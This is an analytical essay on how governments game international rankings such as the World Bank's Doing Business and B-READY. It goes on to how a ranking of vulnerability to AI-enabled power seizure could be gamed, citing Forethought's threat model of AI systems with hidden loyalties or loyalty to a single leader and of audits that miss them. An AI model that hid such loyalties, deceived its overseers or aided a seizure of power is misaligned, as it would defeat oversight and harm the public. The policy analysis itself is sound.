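Even a full package would not have revealed the manipulation of China's score, because staff had changed the inputs and the code would have correctly calculated 78th place from false figures. Outsiders would have needed the individual answers behind each figure. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing every contributor's response, without names, together with the code that combines them. Anyone could then have seen if, for example, five lawyers had answered 30 days and the Bank had recorded 20.

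That recommendation conflicts with protecting contributors. In a country with three insolvency specialists, a justice ministry may recognise one of them from an unusual set of answers. A publisher could release individual answers only where enough people replied, but that would leave out the countries where a single false answer matters most. For those countries, giving an outside board confidential access to the answers seems better, although readers would have to trust the board.

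### Separating scores from loans and advice

Alfaro and colleagues wanted the Bank to stop selling governments advice on raising their scores. Governments could still hire private consultants, who don't set the scores. Alfaro and colleagues also wanted separate staff for scoring and lending, and wanted the Bank's country managers and private-sector arm to have no role in approving the report.

These steps would protect analysts from colleagues who want to please clients, but the World Bank's president would still care what China and the United States think. The Bank describes B-READY as a key instrument of its strategy for private investment and jobs, so it still wants governments to care about the scores. Only an independent publisher could avoid that conflict completely, and it would have to find money and access to officials elsewhere.

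### Whether dropping the overall rank ended the contest

Alfaro and colleagues advised the Bank to publish the indicators without adding them up or ranking countries. They objected to the value judgements in a total score and also argued that rankings invited interference. When the Bank published its *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023), it hadn't yet decided whether to produce an overall score, though it promised to avoid "excessive hype around economy rankings". It eventually chose to publish scores for each pillar and topic, and to group economies into five equal bands on each.

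Journalists went on ranking countries. When the first edition came out in 2024, Reuters named three leaders instead of one: Hungary on regulation, Estonia on public services and Singapore on efficiency.

Rewmi went further and reported an overall ranking, with Rwanda first in Africa on 67.94 points and Senegal ninth on 56.05. The Bank publishes no such total, but someone could have calculated it by averaging the three pillar scores. Rwanda's were 72.54, 59.81 and 71.47, which average 67.94. Morocco came second, only 0.24 points ahead of Mauritius, so a slightly different weighting could have reversed them. If Mauritius complained, the Bank could truthfully reply that it had never ranked the two countries, but this would do little to change how Rewmi's readers saw Mauritius.

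Governments and their supporters can also pick out a flattering detail. An Azerbaijani website that follows the country's rankings announced that the country had come first in financial services in the 2025 edition. The Azerbaijani news agency Trend highlighted fifth place out of 101 for the operational efficiency of internet services. Azerbaijan came 25th for utilities overall. Internet is one of three utilities, utilities are one of ten topics, and efficiency is one of three pillars. If they all count equally, the result Trend highlighted makes up about one ninetieth of the whole assessment.

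These reports show that removing the total didn't stop public comparison. They don't show that governments still press the Bank's staff as hard as before. Governments may have less to gain from pressing, because they can't complain to the Bank about the formula behind an unofficial average. But each government now has 13 published scores to argue about, three for pillars and ten for topics.

The World Bank's new rules for B-READY also haven't faced their hardest test, which is a bad score for a large shareholder. B-READY covered 50 economies in 2024 and 101 in the 2025 edition, which came out on 30 December 2025. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* describes that edition as interim, with a full one to follow in 2026. The full edition doesn't appear to have come out by early October 2026. According to the World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY*, it will add 63 economies, including China,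 India and Saudi Arabia, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2027. Bank staff altered the *Doing Business* data of four countries, and B-READY has so far scored only one of them, Azerbaijan.

Some critics think B-READY is mostly the old report under another name. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, complained in *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) that the Bank had ignored calls for an independent evaluation. Its *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project disregarding civil society concerns* (2024) reported that Bank watchers called B-READY "label washing" because it kept what they saw as a flawed "private-sector first" agenda. The Oakland Institute, a think tank that campaigns on land and development, made a similar charge in *Be Ready to Further Corporate Exploitation*.

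"Label washing" is an unfair criticism of B-READY's method, since *Doing Business* had no large surveys of firms in its scores and gave little credit for protecting workers. It is a fairer criticism of B-READY's purpose, which is still to measure how well a country serves private business, and audit trails can't resolve objections to that purpose.

### Who sees the result

A publisher can also limit who sees its judgements. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs voluntary reviews of countries' readiness for epidemics, called Joint External Evaluations, and releases each report with the country's consent. The IMF assesses how vulnerable its members are to economic crises and keeps the country results confidential. Both give up some of the public pressure that makes rankings effective.

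| Form of disclosure | Who sees the result | Loss of public pressure | Gain in candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ranks, as in *Doing Business* | Everyone | None | None |
| Public bands | Everyone, but with less detail | Small changes attract no attention | Some, except near a boundary |
| Public data without totals, as in B-READY | Everyone, though readers must add it up | There is no official winner or loser | Some, because staff have no overall rank to protect |
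| Release with consent, as at the WHO | The government first, then usually the public | Weak states can refuse | More, if officials trust the evaluators |
| Confidential assessment, as at the IMF | Staff and selected officials | Nearly all | Potentially the most, but colleagues can still apply pressure |

Publishing bands instead of exact ranks would have reduced the effect of the manipulation of *Doing Business*. With 190 economies in five equal groups, the third group would have run from 77th to 114th. China would have been in that group at either 78th or 85th, so Bank leaders would have had no fall to worry about. None of the other three countries would have changed group either.

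But 78th was only two places below the second group, and someone trying to please China might have aimed to get it into that group. Crossing a boundary matters more than moving up one place within a group, as India found when it lost its Free status by two points. Equal groups also always leave a fifth of the countries at the bottom, even if every country has improved. And if the publisher also releases exact scores, as the World Bank does, journalists can ignore the groups.

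The WHO introduced its evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how unreliable countries' reports about themselves were. A government asks for an evaluation and first assesses itself. A team of foreign and international experts then visits, discusses the evidence with local officials, and agrees on scores from 1 to 5 for capacities such as laboratories and disease surveillance. Officials who have invited the team have some reason to admit that a laboratory doesn't work, particularly if they hope that donors will pay to fix it. The hope of funding also gives them a reason to exaggerate the problem, whereas the usual distortion is to understate it.

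A government that keeps bad results secret may still reveal them, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. Suppose five countries have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and readers assume that any silent country has the average score of the silent group. If none publishes, readers assume 50, so the countries with 90 and 70 publish. The average for the other three is then 30, so the country with 50 publishes. That leaves an average of 20, so the country with 30 publishes too. Only the weakest country stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

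In practice, readers often can't tell whether a government is withholding a bad result or was never evaluated, so staying silent hurts a government less than in the example. The WHO has nevertheless published most of its evaluations. A government determined to hide its weaknesses can also avoid asking for an evaluation.

Consent doesn't prevent ranking either. The WHO gives no overall score, but Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation, combined the published results into a "ReadyScore" out of 100 and put countries into bands. As with Rewmi's table, an outsider calculated the total from separate results that the governments had agreed to publish.

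The IMF has a stronger reason for secrecy, because if it announced that a country was close to a financial crisis, investors might pull out their money and cause one. Since 2001 its staff have carried out an internal Vulnerability Exercise, which began with emerging economies after the crises of the late 1990s. With the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, the IMF also privately briefs senior finance officials on unlikely but dangerous risks. It has published a technical account of the exercise, so outside economists can criticise the models without seeing which countries they flag.

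Because the results aren't published, voters, opposition parties and most investors can't use them to press the government to act, and outsiders can't check whether the staff went easy on a powerful member. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that the exercise hadn't covered advanced economies before the 2008 financial crisis, which began in the United States. Secrecy also hadn't made it safe for staff to give a powerful member bad news. The office found that some staff had censored themselves because they didn't expect their managers to back them in a disagreement with a country's authorities.

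## How a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure could be gamed

No ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure appears to exist, so there is no record of a government gaming one. The best way to predict how governments might game one is to look at what it would have to measure and how they already treat rankings of AI policy.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three risk factors that advanced AI would create. Institutions could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to a single leader. AI systems could have hidden loyalties, appearing to work for an institution while serving someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anyone else's.

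According to the April 2025 report, the people most likely to exploit these weaknesses, even in established democracies, are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The report describes all three risk factors as depending on AI much more capable than any that existed at the time. An index published before such systems are in wide use would mostly have to score countries on their preparations. Laws and plans would therefore be tempting indicators, but they are also the easiest for governments to fake.

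### Turning the risk factors into indicators

| Risk factor | Plausible indicator | Who holds the evidence | Cheapest way to improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems loyal to a leader | Number of people who must approve AI-run force | The armed forces and their suppliers | Add approvers whom the leader appoints |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits of the AI systems the state uses | AI companies and their auditors | Open an audit office that the executive controls |
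| Exclusive access | Number of independent institutions that can use the most capable systems | AI companies and the owners of large data centres | Give many institutions an older or weaker system |

Who the approvers are matters more than how many there are, so a government could game a simple count by appointing loyalists. Suppose four approvers each have a veto. If they are independent and each would refuse an unlawful order half the time, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent. If the leader fills the four posts with loyalists who would each refuse only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. A single independent approver, with a 50 percent chance of refusing, would be a better safeguard than the four loyalists, but a simple count would give the loyalists the better score.

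An index that asked only whether an audit had taken place would give a short inspection of the finished product the same credit as a thorough audit. Forethought wants auditors to have full access to a system's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code behind them and the history of its changes. The publisher would also have to check which systems the auditors saw, because a company may use some systems only internally. Even a thorough audit could miss a hidden loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of the auditors' tools.

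Breadth of access is hard to measure because companies often use new systems internally for months before releasing them. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies did not have to tell the public what those internal systems could do. A government could therefore report that its parliament, courts and universities all had advanced AI, even if a few people elsewhere had something much better.

The publisher also has to decide what counts as independent access for countries that buy their AI from abroad. In the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme there, says Parliament should ask whether Britain has "reliable, sovereign access" to the most advanced systems. If ten British institutions all rent the same American system, the publisher could reasonably count them as ten users or as one point of dependence.

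### An invented example

Suppose an index scores countries from 0 to 100 on five equally weighted indicators, where 100 is the most vulnerable. One country averages 70 and its three peers average 65, 60 and 55, so it ranks as the most vulnerable of the four. Its parliament then passes limits on military AI that nobody enforces, and its president sets up an audit office and controls who runs it. Nothing else changes.

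| Indicator | Before | After, scored on the law | After, half law and half practice | After, scored on verified practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on military AI | 80 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Independent audit | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Breadth of access | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Number of people who must approve AI-run force | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Concentration of computing power | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
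| Average | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Place among the four (1st is most vulnerable) | 1st | 4th | Joint 2nd | 1st |

Two easy measures move the country from most to least vulnerable if the publisher scores the law, but leave it where it was if the publisher scores verified practice. Giving law and practice equal weight would still give the government ten points for measures that protect nobody.

To check what happens in practice, the publisher could ask whether the armed forces had ever cancelled or changed a purchase because of the new law, and whether the audit office had published a finding that embarrassed the government. Neither test is conclusive. An audit office that publishes no such findings may have found nothing wrong, but several years without one should make the publisher doubt the office's independence.

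The publisher could also use the worst of the five scores instead of the average, on the theory that one weak safeguard may be enough for someone seeking power. The country would then score 80 both before and after the two paper reforms, because its computing power would be just as concentrated. But sincerely enforcing the law wouldn't improve the score either, and one mistaken figure could determine the whole result. The choice between the two methods depends on whether a seizure requires one safeguard to fail or several, and there are no known cases to settle that.

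### Leaders who may be the threat

A prime minister who wants a better *Doing Business* rank can order a slow registry to work faster and lose nothing by it, but a leader who wants his country to look less vulnerable to an AI-enabled power seizure may have to accept limits on his own power. The leaders who most need restraining therefore have the most to lose from real reform.

The earlier model of real and cosmetic improvement shows how badly this could distort the scores. Suppose an ordinary leader has the model's original numbers, with no audits, while a leader who hopes to keep power illegitimately has a cost parameter for real work of 90 instead of 9.

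| Leader | Real points | Cosmetic points | Total gain | Cosmetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Hopes to keep power illegitimately | 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 99% |

The ordinary leader makes ten times as much real improvement as the dangerous one, but someone who sees only the totals would barely notice the difference. The dangerous leader may also value scoring well more than the model assumes, because a good score would reassure voters and allies.

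Some incentives are helpful, since powerful people also have reason to fear one another. A president may sincerely want protection against a general or the head of an AI company. Forethought hopes that such shared interests will support strong safeguards, provided people agree on them before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power. Once a leader knows, he has reason to enforce only the rules that restrain his rivals.

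For this reason, a publisher might do better to score each potential threat separately. A single average could hide the fact that a government had improved its protection against generals and company executives but not against its own president.

### Secrets that outsiders can't check

Researchers could check official permit times against surveys of firms, and growth figures against satellite images. They have no comparable way to check who can give orders to a military AI system. Few people know the answer, and those who do may commit a crime by telling a ranking's publisher. The answer might also help an attacker, so even an honest government has good reason to keep it secret.

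The publisher would still have to decide how to score indicators it had no information on. Suppose the invented country, before its paper reforms, classifies both its approval rules and the ownership of its computing power. If the publisher averages the other three indicators, the country's score falls from 70 to about 67. A government could therefore improve its score by classifying information on the indicators where it does worst.

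Scoring both secret indicators as 100 would raise the total to 80 and remove that incentive. But it would also penalise a democracy that classified its command arrangements for ordinary military reasons. It might be fairer to leave them blank and publish no total, although that would mean giving up the ranking.

Forethought recommends sharing sensitive information about AI systems with trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties, expert public bodies and independent auditors, and giving the public redacted versions. Where a government does this, the ranking's publisher could ask opposition legislators whether they have received the information. They could answer without revealing its contents, and the government would find it harder to fake their confirmation than to pass a law promising them access.

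This method can fail if opposition politicians exaggerate their grievances or if the government gives them documents that leave out what matters. It also fails in countries without a real opposition, where the publisher would most need it.

### Centralising control in the name of safety

A government can also respond to a poor score by taking control of AI. If the score is poor because a few company executives control powerful systems, a president can propose moving those systems and their data centres into a single state project. This is a sincere response to the danger from executives, but it may increase the danger from the president.

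The invented country's score can depend heavily on how the publisher words an indicator. Suppose the state takes over most of the country's large data centres and changes nothing else. If the indicator measures how much computing power a few private owners control, it might fall from 80 to 20. The country's average would drop to 58, making it the third most vulnerable of the four instead of the first. If the indicator measures how much computing power any one person or body controls, it might rise to 100, and the same policy would raise the average to 74.

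Forethought argues that a single project would make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because no outside developer would have comparable expertise. It would also reduce the number of groups with access to the best systems and leave the armed forces dependent on one supplier. But Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce other risks. Developers would have less reason to race each other, they could spend more on safety, and it might be easier to protect the systems from foreign theft. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce such risks.

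A government may centralise AI without wanting to seize power, so a publisher could score the checks on a centralised project, such as whether a legislature can inspect it, courts can stop it and several organisations can use its systems. A government that centralised AI with those checks should score much better than one that put the project under a president's appointee.

The ranking could make an illegitimate takeover easier to justify, because a president could cite a bad score when asking parliament for emergency powers over AI companies. The publisher could reduce this risk by stating in the indicator that moving control from a company to the head of state earns no points.

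### Companies as well as states

Ranking countries is an awkward way to measure a danger that may lie inside a company. Forethought wrote in 2025 that all the developers of the most advanced AI were based in the United States. An index based only on the locations of companies and data centres would rate the United States as vulnerable and most other countries as safe. But a government that buys an American system also takes on the risk that the system has hidden loyalties, often without the access needed to audit it.

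That government can't change how the American company trains or governs its systems. It can use several suppliers, demand audits in its contracts or keep AI out of some military roles. An index could give it points for those decisions, which would be fairer than scoring it on a foreign company's internal rules. But using several suppliers would help little if they all built their products on the same underlying system.

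Companies would have their own reasons to game the index. A company could earn its home country points by publishing a rule that its AI systems must never help anyone take power illegally, without showing that the systems follow it. Forethought wants companies to publish both their rules and evidence of how well their systems follow them.

A company that opens itself to auditors also risks having them find problems that a secretive competitor could keep hidden. If the index counts reported problems, the more open company makes its country look worse. Companies and governments could then both benefit from fewer or weaker audits. Scoring how much access auditors had, and whether anyone fixed the problems they found, would reduce this incentive.

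Scoring companies and states separately would make responsibility clearer, because a company would find it harder to use its country's good laws to cover for its own failings, and a government wouldn't automatically get credit for a company's good behaviour. But there are only a handful of leading companies, so the publisher would depend heavily on each one's cooperation. A company that disliked its draft assessment could threaten to withdraw its evidence, much as a powerful member government could put pressure on the World Bank.

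### Evidence from existing AI rankings

Several governments already treat a place in an AI ranking as a policy goal. Uzbekistan's national AI strategy, approved in October 2024, aims for the top 50 of the *Government AI Readiness Index* by 2030, according to UzDaily. The president set a similar target a year later, according to Kun.uz's *President Mirziyoyev sets goal for Uzbekistan to join top 50 AI nations* (2025). Saudi Arabia's national strategy aims to place the country among the top 15 in AI, and the government has built its own index to score its agencies, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils AI Readiness Index to Drive Government Tech Transformation*.

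Democracies set such targets too. South Korea wants to be third in the world for digital competitiveness by 2030, according to the OECD's *National Strategy for AI* (2025). Ukraine wants to be among the top three countries for AI adoption in the public sector, according to *+14 spots in a year*, in which its Ministry of Digital Transformation advertises the country's rise in the readiness index.

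Other ministries publicised their results. AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reprinted part of a press release from Cambodia's telecommunications ministry about the country's climb from 145th to 118th. Egypt's ministry announced a rise of 14 places to 51st and a perfect score for policy capacity, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. iAfrica's *Egypt Tops Africa in Oxford Insights’ 2025 Government AI Readiness Index* reported that the minister linked the result to Egypt's second national AI strategy.

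These announcements show that some governments value the rank, but not that they gamed it. They come from countries that rose, since a ministry has little reason to advertise a fall. For the 2025 edition, the publisher also switched from assessing how ready governments were to use AI in public services to assessing how well they could harness it to benefit the public. Egypt climbed 14 places while gaining only 1.9 points, so the new method may partly explain its rise.

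Some ministries advertised ranks that turned out to be wrong. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) replaced the December 2025 edition the following month because it contained incorrect scores and ranks. Egypt's corrected rank was 52nd. Kazakhstan's AI ministry announced 60th place in December, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*, but the corrected rank was 58th. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that the Philippines ranked 49th, but its corrected rank was 43rd.

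The scores for policy capacity suggest that a government might game this index by publishing strategies and making formal commitments. The scores are supposed to cover both the design and the implementation of AI policy. In the corrected edition, Iran received 84.5, Tajikistan 54 and Switzerland 39, even though Switzerland scored 69 for AI infrastructure and Tajikistan 21. These results are hard to explain unless published strategies and formal commitments count for a lot.

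Türkiye received 77 for policy capacity, although the publisher found that the government hadn't kept some commitments from an earlier strategy, as The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* (2026) reported. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues found 13 countries whose AI strategies promised to monitor risks, but only four of those strategies included a detailed method for assessing the risks. An index of vulnerability to power seizure that gave points for such promises would have the same weakness.

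Governments can also help produce the evidence for their scores. The 2024 readiness index took some of its information on national strategies from the OECD's collection of AI policies, according to *Data Critique*, a project hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. A government's contact point can add entries to that collection, as South Korea's did, though OECD analysts may update them. Uzbekistan's entry in the collection cites a rise of 17 places in the readiness index as recognition of the country's progress. When an index and a database draw on each other in this way, one government's claim can look like two independent findings.

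Iida and colleagues have invited governments to submit evidence for the 2026 edition because they think limited transparency has caused them to rank China too low. But a ministry will send documents that help its case, and one with a large staff can send more of them. In a ranking of vulnerability, secrecy could instead improve a state's position, because a state that hid its most dangerous arrangements would look safer if the publisher counted only the dangers it could find.

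Oxford Insights, the consultancy that publishes the readiness index, also works for governments, and lists projects for a Bulgarian ministry, the Kenyan government and several British departments. This resembles the conflict of interest at the World Bank, although there is no public evidence that the consultancy's clients received better scores. A publisher of a vulnerability ranking would have even more reason to avoid such work, since its clients might include the leaders whose power it was assessing.

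The Global Index on Responsible AI does more to separate promises from practice. According to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a release from the index's publisher, the second edition covers 135 countries and found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a government had an active framework, and in 45 percent of cases in the Global South. Some governments may have implemented more than the researchers could find, but the gap is large enough that scoring frameworks alone would be seriously misleading.

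That index relied on a network of 135 regional experts, an average of one per country, so officials might need to pressure only one person. The evidence that governments aim for a particular rank is weaker for this index than for the readiness index. For example, Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* is a newspaper report that doesn't show Jordan's government had set a target.

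Surveying the people who use AI can better test what happens in practice. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) examines how public servants experience AI at work instead of relying on government strategies. A publisher could use a similar survey to find out whether civil servants can challenge an AI system's decision or report misuse. The publisher couldn't safely ask soldiers about classified weapons, so the survey would cover only part of the danger.

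Some AI targets could also raise a country's AI readiness score while making it more vulnerable to power seizure. Vietnam, for example, wants data and AI to support 60 percent of administrative decisions by 2030, according to VNA's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030*. Reaching that target would probably help its readiness score, but without good safeguards it would also make the administration more dependent on systems whose loyalties outsiders might not be able to check.

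Governments can already choose which AI ranking to cite. Hindustan Times' *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* reports that India is 27th in the readiness index but among the top three in a Stanford index that emphasises talent, research and start-ups. In July 2026 a Chinese research centre released its own AI governance index, which ranked China second to the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Two indices can differ for good reasons, but a government that scores poorly on vulnerability could cite a high readiness score as if it answered the criticism.

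Governments that don't like any of these choices can refuse to take part. The AI score in OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* relies on governments' answers to a survey, and it has no 2025 figures for Germany or the United States because neither took part. If a vulnerability ranking relied on governments' answers in the same way, the United States could keep itself and the AI companies based there out of the ranking.

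## The political and diplomatic costs of publishing such a ranking

Public coup forecasts are the nearest precedent for a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. Since 2012 a few researchers have published estimates of each country's risk of a coup, and governments have hardly reacted, even though the estimates imply that their own soldiers might overthrow them. Governments would probably resist a vulnerability ranking more, because it would need more from them and be a more direct criticism of them.

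### What the coup forecasters published

Jay Ulfelder, an American political scientist, published yearly coup forecasts from 2012 to 2015. His 2013 map sorted countries into three groups, according to *The countries most at risk for a coup in 2013* (Dixon, 2013). For 2014 he divided them into fifths. The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014) quotes his estimate that nearly 80 percent of the countries with coup attempts that year would be in the top fifth.

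The *Washington Post* used the 2013 data to map the 30 countries most likely to have a coup, so Ulfelder's use of broad groups didn't stop the newspaper from singling out the countries at highest risk. Africa Is Country's *A year of coups* (2014) called the next year's map pointless. It complained that the newspaper's headline had changed from countries "at risk" of a coup to countries "most likely" to have one, although even the highest risks were well below 50 percent.

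The 2017 forecast in Good Authority gave each country a percentage chance of a coup attempt, with Burundi highest at 12 percent. The forecasters expected about five attempts worldwide, which they thought was probably an overestimate. Even if all five had happened in the 30 countries they listed as most at risk, at least 25 of those countries would have had none. In Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017), the forecasters wrote that most of the models' warnings would be false alarms.

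CoupCast, which the NGO One Earth Future managed from 2016, estimated each national leader's coup risk every month. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind. One Earth Future handed it to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and the published estimates end in August 2021. CoupCast's web page, now run by a researcher at the University of Kentucky, describes a relaunch planned for spring 2025.

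There is no public sign that a government forced the handover. One Earth Future's executive director gave the project up partly because he had come to doubt that its predictions could meaningfully affect policy, according to *Predicting Regime Change*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ulfelder's forecasts also ended without any known government pressure. Both projects depended on a few people, and a publisher of a vulnerability ranking could run out of staff or money before it faced any retaliation.

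### Why governments objected so little

The only government response that is easy to find is Thailand's. The 2017 forecast ranked Thailand second, with an 11 percent risk of a coup, when the generals who had seized power in 2014 still governed. A defence ministry spokesman told Khaosod English (2017) that this left an 89 percent chance of no coup, and that a risk of 60 or 70 percent would be alarming. The army chief said Thais should know better than the foreign media, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Govt denies 'Washington Post' assertion Thailand faces high risk of coup* (2017). Neither man is reported to have threatened the forecasters or demanded a correction, even though the forecast wrongly stated that Thailand was still under martial law, an error Khaosod English pointed out.

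Governments could easily ignore the forecasts because the percentages were low and no lender or aid agency appears to have tied money to them. The forecasters used public data, such as national income and past coups, so an offended government had nothing to withhold. The forecasts also didn't accuse anyone in office of wrongdoing, since they drew partly on events that current leaders couldn't have controlled, such as coups from decades earlier.

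Governments can react much more angrily to a specific claim. When a news outlet reported a coup scare in Nigeria, the information minister called the report a "heinous act of disinformation" and blamed detractors who wanted to destabilise the country (Nigeria's Ministry of Information, *FG: Report of Coup Scare Fake, Act of Disinformation*). A statement that a country's president controls the only office auditing the army's AI would resemble the Nigerian report more than an 11 percent risk estimate, so the mild Thai response is weak evidence that governments would tolerate a vulnerability ranking.

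### How publication could cause harm

A badly ranked state could stop cooperating. Suppose a defence ministry lets researchers interview the officials who buy its AI systems, and the next edition scores the country poorly because of what those officials said. The ministry cancels further interviews, and other ministries learn that openness can lower a country's score. The publisher then has to rely on published laws, which are easier to game, so later editions become less accurate. Coup forecasters never had this problem because they didn't need such interviews.

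Individual researchers could suffer too. In 2025 the Thai authorities detained Paul Chambers, an American scholar of the country's military, on a charge of insulting the monarchy. According to an article on Thai coup risk by CFR, an American think tank, the writing that led to the charge was no different from much of his other work, and the army's action badly damaged trade talks with the United States. Although his case had nothing to do with a ranking, it shows that an army can punish a researcher even when doing so harms its own government's foreign relations.

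A ranking could do harm in domestic politics by making the safeguards one party's cause. After the 2017 forecast, a politician from Thailand's Democrat Party said his country should have ranked first. Such remarks are ordinary politics and often useful. But if an opposition party campaigns on a bad vulnerability score, the governing party has a reason to attack the publisher and vote against its recommended reforms. The next government might then repeal whatever had passed. Using the score this way would make the consensus Forethought hopes for harder to build.

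A leader could also use a bad score as a reason to remove people. If the publisher finds that a few officers could misuse military AI, the president can say he is protecting the country, dismiss the independent officers and promote loyalists. That would leave fewer people to refuse an unlawful order from him. Turkey's government purged and imprisoned many people after the failed coup of 2016. *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* (Reyna and Ben Hammou) reports that in May 2022 Mali's military government said it had stopped a Western-backed coup by soldiers and detained ten people, but gave few details. Neither government is known to have cited a forecast or seems to have needed one to justify its actions.

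A government could use an honest research finding to make a purge of the courts look more respectable. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study of 150 countries by master's students, reports that stronger judicial constraints on the executive are associated with a higher risk of coups. The students suggest that ruling groups sometimes use the courts as weapons, which is a reason to make courts more independent. But a president who wanted to weaken the courts could cite the correlation and leave out the explanation.

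Rival states could easily use the scores as propaganda. The 2017 forecasters noted that Russian sources were already claiming a coup might occur in the United States. They also worried about their own data, which classed Ukraine's 2014 uprising as a coup. One of them thought it looked more like a successful mass protest, and disliked that the label supported Russian propaganda about Ukraine's government. If a hostile broadcaster repeats a country's vulnerability score every week, politicians who want better safeguards may face accusations from their opponents of helping the enemy.

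Propagandists don't always need a real finding. Spanish-language media reported that a registry of coups kept by the Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, had documented more than 300 cases of American involvement in coup attempts. Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* states that no such study exists and that its records don't identify which foreign governments were involved. Keeping a vulnerability ranking private would deprive a rival of a real number to quote, but the rival could still make one up. If the ranking were public, the publisher could at least show readers that the number was false.

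### Whether detailed scores would help plotters

A detailed vulnerability ranking might also help someone plan a seizure of power. The usual reply is that much of the evidence is already public, and for ordinary coups this is true. The Cline Center offers data on 1,161 coups, attempts and conspiracies since 1945. University of Illinois News Bureau's *New interactive dashboard will help policymakers better understand global instability* quotes the centre's director as saying that governments, intelligence agencies and companies use it widely. The code and data behind a set of 2020 coup forecasts are also online, according to Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*

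This reply works for general scores but not for every detail. A colonel learns nothing useful from reading that his country has had many coups, but he might learn a lot from reading that two officers can activate a drone unit without asking anyone else. This matters more because coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. Insiders may already know such details, but a foreign intelligence service or a company executive may not. Even public facts can become more dangerous when a researcher collects them in one place and marks the weakest safeguards.

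The score could also influence people. Good Authority describes coups as partly a game of expectations, in which plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. Its 2017 forecast gave separate chances of success and failure, and estimated that a coup attempt in Russia was twice as likely to fail as to succeed. If officers believed a published estimate that a seizure would succeed, more of them might join it. There is no evidence that a forecast has ever had this effect, and people in the middle of a coup presumably have better sources. Still, a vulnerability ranking doesn't need to include the odds of success, and readers would lose little if it left them out.

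For specific weaknesses, a publisher could borrow a practice from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. But a head of state may benefit from the weakness. The publisher would do better to inform the government and a committee of the legislature at the same time, so that the head of state couldn't use the delay to exploit a weakness nobody else knew about.

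### The United States

The United States is the country most likely to cause trouble for a publisher. Ordinary coup models usually rate it as fairly safe. The 2017 forecast gave it a 2 percent risk and placed it 103rd of 161, worse than almost every other rich democracy, partly because its infant mortality was higher. The LSE students' model failed to predict the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021. Models trained on past coups are of little use for assessing a country that hasn't had one.

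A vulnerability ranking could reach a very different result, depending on how much weight it gave to concentrated AI capability. Suppose an invented country hosts the leading AI companies and has fairly good safeguards. It scores 95 for concentrated capability and 30 for weak safeguards, where 100 is the most vulnerable. Another country buys its AI abroad and has poor safeguards, so it scores 10 and 75. If w is the weight on capability, their totals are:

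Host country: 95w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 65w

Buying country: 10w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 65w

The host and the buyer score the same when capability has a weight of about 35 percent. At 25 percent, the host scores 46 and the buyer 59, so the buyer looks more vulnerable. At 50 percent the order reverses, with the host at 62.5 and the buyer at 42.5. With no past cases to base the weight on, the publisher would in effect be choosing whether the United States ranked near the top, and people in Washington would know that.

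Forethought gives a reason to take the host country especially seriously, which is that a successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI might let its leaders dominate the rest of the world. But a publisher that raised the American score for this reason would be mixing the consequences of a seizure with its likelihood. Publishing the two separately would be clearer, as would showing how each country's rank changes under several sets of weights chosen before the scoring begins.

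Those precautions wouldn't protect a publisher that depended on American money. Freedom House lost most of its programmes when the US government cut foreign aid, apparently for reasons unrelated to its scores. A publisher in the same position would have to wonder whether giving the United States a harsh score would force it to close. If it gave a mild score, readers would suspect cowardice even if the score was right.

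A vulnerability ranking could avoid an argument over the United States by leaving it out, but it would then miss most of its subject, because many of the leading AI companies are based there. Coup forecasters have left it out before. Predictive Heuristics described its monthly forecasts of irregular leadership changes in 2015 as covering a large number of countries "but excluding the US". The same forecasters had worked for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funded. There is no evidence that the funding caused the exclusion, and they included the United States in their 2017 coup forecast.

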